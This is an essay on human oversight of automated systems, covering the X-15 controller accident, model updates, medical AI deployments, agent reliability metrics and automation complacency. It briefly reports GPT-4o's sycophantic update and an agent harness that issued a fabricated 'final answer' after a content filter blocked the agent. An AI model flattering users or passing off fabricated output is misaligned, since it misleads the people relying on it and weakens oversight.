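Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated how much initiative software should take. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland wanted displays that people could explore through quick, reversible actions. His best argument was that people can take responsibility for their decisions if they understand the display, can predict what the system will do and feel in control of it. He also thought that people would notice things no programmer had anticipated. For example, some odd lines in a plot of 4,700 young offenders' cases turned out to be groups arrested in drug raids, whose treatment plans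 had all been settled at the same time.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab argued for software agents, which learn a user's interests, track changes in them, and act without waiting for a command. She said the web was too large, disorganised and changeable for anyone to survey on a screen, and that people with too much to do have to delegate.

Delegating work to an agent leaves open Shneiderman's question about who is responsible for it, even though Maes was right that nobody could inspect everything. Shneiderman describes lending his autofocus camera to a colleague who did not know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Almost all the photographs were unusable, and Shneiderman was willing to divide the blame between himself, the colleague and the manufacturer. Similarly, a reviewer who has to answer for an agent's work needs to know how the agent behaves and to be told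 when that behaviour changes.

### The X-15's adaptive flight controller

A flight controller can adapt within seconds. The third X-15, an American experimental rocket aircraft, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its gain, meaning how far the control surfaces moved in response to a given command. The surfaces need to move farther in the thin air at high altitude than in dense air. The MH-96 also turned on the small thrusters that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for the control surfaces to work. *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*, a report by staff at NASA's Flight Research Center, covers the controller's use up to 354,200 feet, and NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes it as successfully proven on earlier flights. The aircraft broke up on its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major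 Michael Adams.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a later NASA analysis by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the start of the accident to an experiment on the wingtip. One minute after launch, the experiment's motor began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required environmental tests of such equipment because it did not count as critical to flight. Adams reported computer and instrument warning lights, and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft. The flight controller on the ground kept telling him he was "looking real good".

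Adams switched to direct control of the thrusters, but the evidence indicates that he forgot to disengage the MH-96. He also seems to have misread an instrument that had two display modes. The aircraft went into a spin and came out of it in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation in which each correction overshoots and causes the next. The system swung the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up.

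Barshi and colleagues attribute the start of the accident to the electrical disturbance, and the break-up to the loads from these oscillations and therefore to the controller. They also conclude that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and its design allowed a controller fault to interfere with the pilot's commands. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's abnormal behaviour with detailed models of the aircraft and controller. This supports the technical account, though a simulation cannot establish what Adams saw or believed.

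The original accident board also considered whether Adams had become disoriented. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board recommended a heading indicator for the control room and medical screening of future pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, but this does not rule it out later in the flight.

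*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, the summary of a NASA safety review, describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. That is hard to interpret without knowing how many crewed flights used such a controller. NASA has since borrowed ideas from the X-15's controller for its Space Launch System rocket, so its engineers evidently didn't rule out adaptive controllers.

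The hand-over to manual control is the worrying part for designers of human oversight. Adams took control of the thrusters while the adaptive system was still acting on the aircraft, and at the busiest moment of the flight he had to remember a separate step to stop it. Taking manual control should disconnect the adaptive system automatically wherever that is safe. Otherwise, the display should show clearly that the system is still acting.

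### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

Many current systems change only when their developer retrains them. The reviewer sees stable behaviour for weeks or months, then a sudden change, and is usually told that the system has improved. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues tested whether such an improvement also makes the person and model perform better together.

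Participants repeatedly decided whether to follow a model's advice, and learned from experience where it tended to fail. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the model, which was right 80% of the time, with one that was right 85% of the time. The team of participant and model performed better if the new model's errors fitted what the participant had already learned. If the new model made errors in cases where the old one had been reliable, the team did worse, even though the new model was more accurate.

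For example, suppose a program reads 1,000 forms, of which 200 are handwritten. The old version misreads every handwritten form and no typed ones. The reviewer has noticed this, so they redo all the handwritten forms correctly and accept the typed ones unread. Two possible updates would each reduce the program's errors from 200 to 150.

| Per 1,000 forms | Old version | Update without new errors | Update with new errors |
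|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten forms misread | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Typed forms misread | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Program's accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Errors left after review | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With the second update, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 100% to 33%, even though they work exactly as before. Bansal and colleagues define compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. For this update, it is 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. The two updates have the same accuracy but differ in compatibility.

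People in the experiment did adjust to the update, and the team's performance settled again after some time. They had many quick rounds to learn the new pattern. A benefits officer who hears about a wrong decision only when someone appeals could take much longer to adjust.

Developers can reduce the problem during retraining by penalising the new model more heavily for mistakes that the old one did not make, though this may reduce the new model's accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to each user, which makes sense because people who handle different cases learn different things about the same model. In its simulations, the benefit varied widely between groups of users. Tailoring the model to each reviewer would also bring back the telephone-support problem.

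Changes to language models can reach users with little warning. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too ready to flatter users and endorse what they said. The company said that its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it prominently. Someone using the model to criticise a draft could easily miss this kind of change, because people are less likely to question an answer that agrees with them.

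Medical regulation handles planned changes more formally. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with the product. Under guidance for AI software finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, specifies how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without submitting new applications. For example, a company might retrain a program that detects strokes so that it also works with images from a new scanner.

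This is much better than an unannounced update, but a change can pass the planned tests and still be unsafe for the program's existing users. The stroke program could find more strokes overall while missing a kind of bleeding that the old version had always flagged. Radiologists who relied on the program to catch that bleeding would then miss it more often. A plan could guard against this by limiting new errors as well as setting a minimum accuracy, and by requiring a test with radiologists when the program starts making errors on different kinds of cases.

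### Giving work back to the person

Changes in what the software does can also help the reviewer. People tend to check a mostly reliable system less than they should, and having them do the task themselves from time to time may counter this. Adaptive automation does this by shifting tasks between person and machine during the work.

In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the idea in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a program dealt with engine faults, and they had to catch any fault the program missed. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took it over. The control groups left it to the program throughout.

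All the groups detected few of the program's failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then worked manually for 10 minutes, and both detected significantly more failures once the program was running again. This is encouraging because the remedy was short and left the program unchanged. The experiment does not show how long the benefit would last over weeks of work, or whether a different kind of interruption would have worked as well.

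Frequent hand-overs might themselves harm performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this with 24 young adults who steered, watched gauges and managed fuel. Three groups of six each had one of the tasks automated. They worked manually for 10 minutes, with automation for 10 and manually for another 10, and repeated this cycle until they had completed it four times. A fourth group of six had no automation. Automating one task helped people track a target and watch the gauges, though this benefit shrank with practice. Parasuraman and colleagues found no sustained decline when people returned to manual work.

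With six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in performance. The tracking scores were also averaged over 10 minutes, which could hide poor tracking in the first half-minute. Such a brief lapse would matter a great deal to a pilot, though little to someone checking invoices.

Deciding when to hand a task to automation adds work too. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, let some participants press a button to automate a tracking task for 10 seconds at a time. Each had a counterpart whose task switched at the same times but who had no button. The participants with the button did worse on a second task and reported a higher workload than their counterparts. Since the switches were the same for both groups, the extra burden probably came from having to decide. Participants who pressed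 the button more often also tracked worse, but they may have pressed it because they were already struggling.

In a separate experiment, Bailey and colleagues switched the task automatically according to electrical activity in the participant's brain. These participants did not perform significantly better than others who received the same switches regardless of their own brain activity. For ordinary office work, scheduling an occasional period without automation therefore looks like a better first choice than a button or a sensor. A claims officer might decide the first ten claims on a Monday without the program, then go back to checking its decisions for the rest of the day.

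### Freeze, announce, stage or retest

An organisation can freeze its software by staying on one version, so that what reviewers know about it stays valid. This is a good default where mistakes are serious, but the conditions in which the software is used keep changing. Digital could not have frozen R1 for long, because the company kept adding components to its catalogue. A supplier may also withdraw the old version. Freezing is therefore most useful for choosing when a change happens and preparing for it.

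Announcing a change helps only if the message tells reviewers what to do differently. "The program now reads most handwriting, but it misreads some typed forms" shows them where to look, whereas "Accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%" may lead them to check less carefully. To write the first message, someone can run both versions on the same 1,000 past cases with known answers and read the cases that only the new version gets wrong. In the forms example, there would be 100 such cases, more than enough to reveal a pattern.

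Past cases will not reveal every problem with a new version, so the organisation can also give it to a few reviewers first. It should compare their final decisions with those of colleagues using the old version, because the program's accuracy alone would not show whether reviewers were catching fewer of its errors. The old version has to remain available in case the new one does worse. Running two versions at once can confuse people who move between teams, so the trial should have an end date.

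Retesting the software and its reviewers together gives the best protection, but it takes time and needs a fixed version to test. Software that learns from every case changes before the test is finished. The organisation could group the changes into monthly updates and test each one, or restrict what the software may change between tests. For instance, a spam filter could keep learning which messages to move to the junk folder, where the recipient can still find them, but start deleting a new kind of message only after a test.

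## Judging what a demonstration shows about daily use

A test result holds for the conditions of the test, which may differ from those of daily work. Whoever arranges a demonstration chooses the cases, prepares the inputs and is usually on hand if something breaks. A sales presentation obviously leaves out the difficulties of daily use, but a careful study in a medical journal can leave them out too. Three medical systems are useful examples because researchers published figures for them both before and after hospitals and clinics adopted them.

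### Chosen cases: marks on mammograms

In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women for breast cancer. The software marks suspicious spots, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Much of the evidence that it would help came from old images of women who later turned out to have cancer. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) studied 115 cancers that radiologists had missed although they were visible enough to justify a recall. The software marked 89 of them, so the researchers concluded that it could prevent 77% of such misses without increasing recalls.

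That conclusion assumed that radiologists would act on all 89 marks and dismiss the false marks on everyone else's images. In ordinary screening, only about 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer to find. If the software puts two false marks on each examination, a radiologist reading 1,000 examinations has to dismiss about 2,000 false marks to benefit from a few correct ones, and would have found most of those cancers without the software.

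*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) covers 43 American centres, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, radiologists correctly cleared 90.2% of healthy women before the change and 87.2% after it, which means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about 20%. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 examinations before and 4.20 after, a difference that chance could easily explain.

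These were early versions of the software, and some radiologists were still getting used to it. But Lehman and colleagues found no benefit in 625,625 later examinations either (*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, 2015). Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without the software, which no longer led to extra false alarms. Centres had chosen whether to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways. However, the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without it found a smaller share of the cancers when they used it.

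### Data from the same source: Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. Epic, which supplies patient-record software, built a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

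Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, measured an AUC of 0.63 for the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They studied 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of the 6,971 stays it flagged involved sepsis. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the patients it could have helped most.

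Epic had developed the model on records from three health systems. A hospital's records reflect its patients' illnesses, but also its own habits, such as which tests doctors order and how staff code a diagnosis. A model can learn those habits. Testing it on held-back records from the same hospitals won't reveal this, because those records reflect the same habits.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests. Epic's figure was therefore achievable, but a hospital could not know whether it would get 0.83 or do worse than guessing until it tested the model.

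Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's records, whereas the first used the same fixed weights everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems. This looks like an improvement, though performance still varied a lot between institutions and most alerts were still false.

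A model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts when the condition is uncommon. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. In a test of 500 patients with sepsis and 500 without, it raises 400 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so 89% are correct. On a ward where 50 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so only 30% are correct. The model performs no worse on the ward, but most of the alerts a nurse answers there will be for patients without sepsis.

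### Poor inputs and missing work practices: eye screening in Thailand

In early studies, Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease performed about as well as specialists, with sensitivity and specificity above 90%. It was also expected to give a result in about ten minutes, while some patients in Thailand waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports on the system's introduction at 11 Thai clinics, where it ran into trouble before it could make a diagnosis.

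Nurses there photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they could not darken properly. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Rejecting them was safer than guessing, but the study's rules sent those patients to a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Some nurses could see that an eye in a rejected image looked healthy, and some discouraged patients from taking part for fear of sending them on an unnecessary trip. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads and left people queuing.

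The original accuracy claim largely held up when Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested the system in Thailand's national screening programme and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%. The earlier studies used existing images, so they couldn't measure what happened when a nurse in a bright room failed to get a usable one. The project's researchers eventually changed the procedure so that specialists looked at the rejected images before anyone had to travel.

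### Rare cases and a developer standing by

A small test contains few rare cases, and may contain none. If a program makes no serious mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be 1%, since a program with that rate would make none in 300 cases about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a serious mistake. R1's experts examined 50 orders, too few to include most of the special cases that later came up in the plants.

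Even a long test can be misleading if the developer keeps fixing things during it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tests agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff choose the software that runs the agent in each test, adjust it to remove spurious failures, restart runs when the equipment breaks, and check suspicious successes for cheating. This is a sensible way to measure what a model is capable of, but a company that buys the model gets the same capability without the staff who restarted the runs.

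In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a failure of this sort in published records of agents answering questions. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then issued a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A developer watching the screen would probably have noticed, but in unattended use the program would have delivered the answer like any other.

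### A trial that tested the whole procedure

The Swedish MASAI trial is a better model for testing a system before wide use. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI software assessed the images first. The software's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists would read an examination, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

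Earlier results, as ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports, were a 44% reduction in screen-reading work and a 29% increase in cancers detected. The main outcome took longer to measure. It was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one, after screening has found nothing. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give these final results:

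| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the AI procedure would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed. ecancer reported that AI had reduced the rate by 12%, but the trial doesn't establish that there was any reduction.

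The figures imply that radiologists found roughly 75 more cancers at screening in the AI group, while only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found later, or perhaps never have caused trouble. Finding some of them early may still save lives, but the gain in sensitivity and the trial's other results so far can't show how many.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the old mammography software had when it was approved. MASAI compared radiologists using the software with Sweden's usual procedure, in women who had come for routine screening. The researchers could also use interval cancers to find what both the software and the radiologists had missed. A clinic that already uses one radiologist per image should expect a smaller saving in work, because most of the saving came from dropping the second reading.

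### How errors add up over a long task

Mammography software makes one kind of judgement about each image. An agent that processes an insurance claim may have to find the policy, read a medical report, check a limit, calculate a payment and write a letter, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that they all succeed is pⁿ.

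| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A demonstration in which an agent gets a single step right 99% of the time is weak evidence that it can complete a 100-step task. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks, the agent would need to get 99.95% of its steps right.

The formula underestimates success when failures cluster. Suppose a system gets every step right in 95% of tasks and every step wrong in the other 5%. Its success rate per step is 95%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 36% of 20-step tasks, but it completes 95% of them. Real agents fall between this extreme and the independent failures that the formula assumes. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks,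 failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Errors also carry over from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but agents rarely acted on it. A language model classified the runs, and nobody has yet checked its judgements against those of human readers. Still, the pattern suggests that people who review only the finished product may miss an early error, because the work can be consistent and still be based on a false fact from the first page.

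An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues found no case in which an agent fully removed the error, but they studied only failed runs, which would usually exclude an agent that had recovered completely.

A human check partway through a task also helps, but many tasks can still fail. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and a person reviews the work after every ten. Each block of ten has a 60% chance of being right before review. If the reviewer catches 40% of faulty blocks, repairs them fully and spoils no correct ones, that chance rises to 76%. The chance that both blocks are right rises from 36% to 58%, which is a large improvement but still leaves more than two tasks in five wrong.

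### What a time horizon measures

METR summarises an agent's performance on long tasks as a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can do and is not directly related to how long the agent can be left alone.

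In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that can test such a capable model. PulseAugur's *Claude Mythos Preview surpasses evaluation limits, showing rapid AI progress* puts the horizon at 80% success at about three hours.

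Somebody deciding whether to let an agent work unchecked usually cares about a much higher success rate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method. If the curve through 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80% kept its shape, it would reach 99% at about four minutes. This extrapolation is crude and its starting point is uncertain, so the true figure could be very different. But it illustrates how a model can do some work that takes a person two days and still be unreliable on work that takes ten minutes.

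The tasks are also tidier than the work in most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, include everything the agent needs, and have answers that a computer can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task much faster.

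### Whether the gap is closing

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on airline customer service tasks and on general research tasks using a web browser and files. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded instructions, introduced faults in the tools, and had the agents rate their own confidence.

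One of their measures, outcome consistency, is particularly relevant to human review. Each task is scored (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts in which the agent completes it, and the scores are averaged over all tasks. An agent that always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two scores 1. An agent that completes each of the ten tasks 80% of the time scores 0.36. Both are 80% accurate, but a reviewer could learn to take over the two tasks the first agent always fails, while the second agent could fail on any of the ten.

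Over the two years, the models' accuracy rose considerably, but their overall reliability improved only a little and their consistency remained low. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. On the research tasks, however, confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help a reviewer find the wrong answers. These results may not hold for other work, because they come from only two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each.

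Better models may well close the gap anyway. METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, which have risen together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are the company's own estimates, but they come from actual work.

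The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a gloomier conclusion from similar data. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Forecasts based on benchmarks give lengths 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark measures task length by how long people new to a project take. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which can happen even if agents are improving quickly at real work, as long as benchmark scores rise faster.

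Progress also varies with the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), rapid gains continued on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

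The optimists are probably right that agents will soon be reliable enough for many tasks that they now fail, but an organisation still has to find out whether its own task is one of them. Even the length of a task is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller advance for a model than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

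### "A person will check it"

Developers and buyers often count on human review to make up for a system's mistakes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found this practice common in a survey of 86 agent systems in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 teams that reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said ten or fewer. Of the 31 that described how they evaluated outputs, 74% relied on human evaluation. The survey drew on the researchers' professional networks in 2025, so these shares may not hold for agents in general.

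Interviews with 20 teams help explain why. Most had no set of test cases with known answers, and some used expert review while they built one. With insurance agents, a mistake might come to light only when a payment went wrong or a patient's approval was delayed. A human reviewer lets such a team start work before it knows how reliable the system is. Rabanser and colleagues call this reviewer a "reliability backstop" and say this arrangement made coding assistants popular despite their mistakes.

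Having a person check an agent's work is a reasonable backstop, and programmers have an advantage because they can run the code and its tests. But anyone who relies on this check is assuming a catch rate that nobody has measured. Pan and colleagues record how often teams use reviewers, but not how many errors those reviewers catch. At the 40% catch rate used in the earlier examples, most of an agent's mistakes would still get through.

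From the start, a radiologist reviewed every mark the mammography software made and was free to ignore any of them, but the combination found no more cancers than radiologists did alone. Adding a reviewer creates a new system that needs its own test, with the people, workload and time limits it will have in use.

### From demonstration to daily use

An organisation can learn a good deal about a system before it affects anyone. It can start by running the system on past cases chosen at random from recent work, without removing illegible scans or half-completed forms. Someone has to determine the right answers without seeing the system's answers. If the system gets 30 of 1,000 cases wrong, its true error rate is probably between 2% and 4%. The choice of cases matters a lot. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that both the ranking of agents and the decision to use one can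 change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

Tests on past cases use records the office has already processed, so the next step is a silent trial on live cases. The system processes cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions work as usual without seeing its output. This exposes missing inputs, slow connections and answers that come too late. Many accuracy tests count a sepsis alert as a success even if it appears after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, when it is no longer useful on the ward. The silent trial also records how well staff do without the system, which the organisation will need for later comparison. A hospital should decide beforehand what to do if the silent system flags a patient who may be in immediate danger.

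A silent trial can't show how people respond to the output, because they never see it. To learn that, the organisation can release the system in stages, beginning with a few teams and with work where mistakes are easy to reverse. Some teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews let an agent write reports for engineers but gave it no way to change the live system. If more teams are willing than the first stage needs, choosing the first teams at random makes it fairer to compare their final decisions with those of teams still working the old way.

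An organization should write down a stopping rule before it releases a system, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. If an office audits 200 final decisions each week and expects 2% to be wrong, it should find about four errors per audit. It could agree to suspend the system if an audit finds ten or more, which would happen by chance in fewer than one week in 100 if the true error rate were still 2%. If the true rate rose to 6%, audits would trigger the rule in about three weeks out of four. For a mistake that could kill someone, a single case should be enough to suspend the system. A named person needs the authority to apply the rule, and staff must still be able to do the work by hand once the system is off.

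## How reviewers miss errors

People gradually lose skills they no longer use, which makes it hard to keep staff ready to take over from a machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that this is part of a larger problem, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest. The remaining work usually includes watching the machine for failures, which people do badly when failures are rare.

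### The job that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can alert the person instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and a person who has seen it work for months has little reason to check. Making the operator keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer can tick a box marked "I have reviewed this decision" without paying attention to the decision.

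Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to judge the output. Organisations often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than their staff, then ask the staff to check those decisions. Bainbridge argued that people cannot follow such a computer's rules in real time, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. When the reviewer and the computer disagree, it is unclear whose answer should stand, since the organisation bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough. She thought that if people must check the details, the computer has to use methods they can follow and work at a pace they can keep up with, even if this makes it less efficient.

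The reviewer may also know too little about the case. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who steps in only when the machine fails has not had that time. A person who approves the last step of an agent's long task is in a similar position if they saw none of the earlier steps.

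The half-hour limit is too strict as a general rule. In the experiments by Norman Mackworth that Bainbridge cites, people missed more signals after the first half-hour but still reported most of them. Her point about checking a better decision-maker is strong when the person and the computer have the same information, but weaker when they don't. A benefits officer who has read a letter that the program never received can correct the program without being better than it at anything else.

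### Complacency: missing failures in plain view

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so that its failures go unnoticed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, devised what became the standard test of it. In a flight simulation, participants had to steer, manage fuel and catch engine faults that a program missed, the same three tasks as in the 1996 experiment on giving work back to people. Each fault appeared on a gauge, so participants needed no expertise to spot it.

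For some participants, the program caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was about the same in both arrangements, but people detected only 33% of the program's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 82% when it varied, probably because the changes gave them a reason to keep looking at the gauges.

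When monitoring the engine was the only task, people detected nearly all the failures, even with constant reliability. The faults were evidently easy to see, and the other two tasks had drawn people's attention away. This also helps to explain why Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found little sign of complacency in an early experiment. Their participants had no task except to watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with or without an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed once early and once late. People who had the aid were slower to notice the first failure but not the second, and overall they detected conflicts about as well as people without it.

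These failures were far more frequent than most reviewers would see at work. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore tested a program that failed only once in 30 minutes. People were less likely to detect the failure when they had other tasks, and also when it came near the end of the session rather than the start. Their task was closer to that of a pharmacist whose dosing program makes one serious mistake a month, although the pharmacist also has years of training and is responsible for a patient.

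*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

Although buyers normally want a system that performs steadily, constant reliability makes reviewers less alert. Nobody should make a program erratic to prevent this. But if a program misses one fault in eight and its reviewer catches a third of those, about 8 faults in every 100 still get through. People caught nearly everything when monitoring was their only task, and a buyer who assumed the same of this reviewer would expect almost no faults to get through.

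### Automation bias: doing what the aid does

In the complacency experiments, people watched a program that acted by itself, while other experiments tested aids that told people what to do. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without such an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in detail an experiment with the same design.

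Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on a map. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and map were always right.

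| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Six events the aid failed to announce: noticed | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) |
| Six wrong instructions: not followed | 2.08 (35%) | no instructions to follow |
| 88 events the aid announced correctly: answered correctly | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Total correct out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

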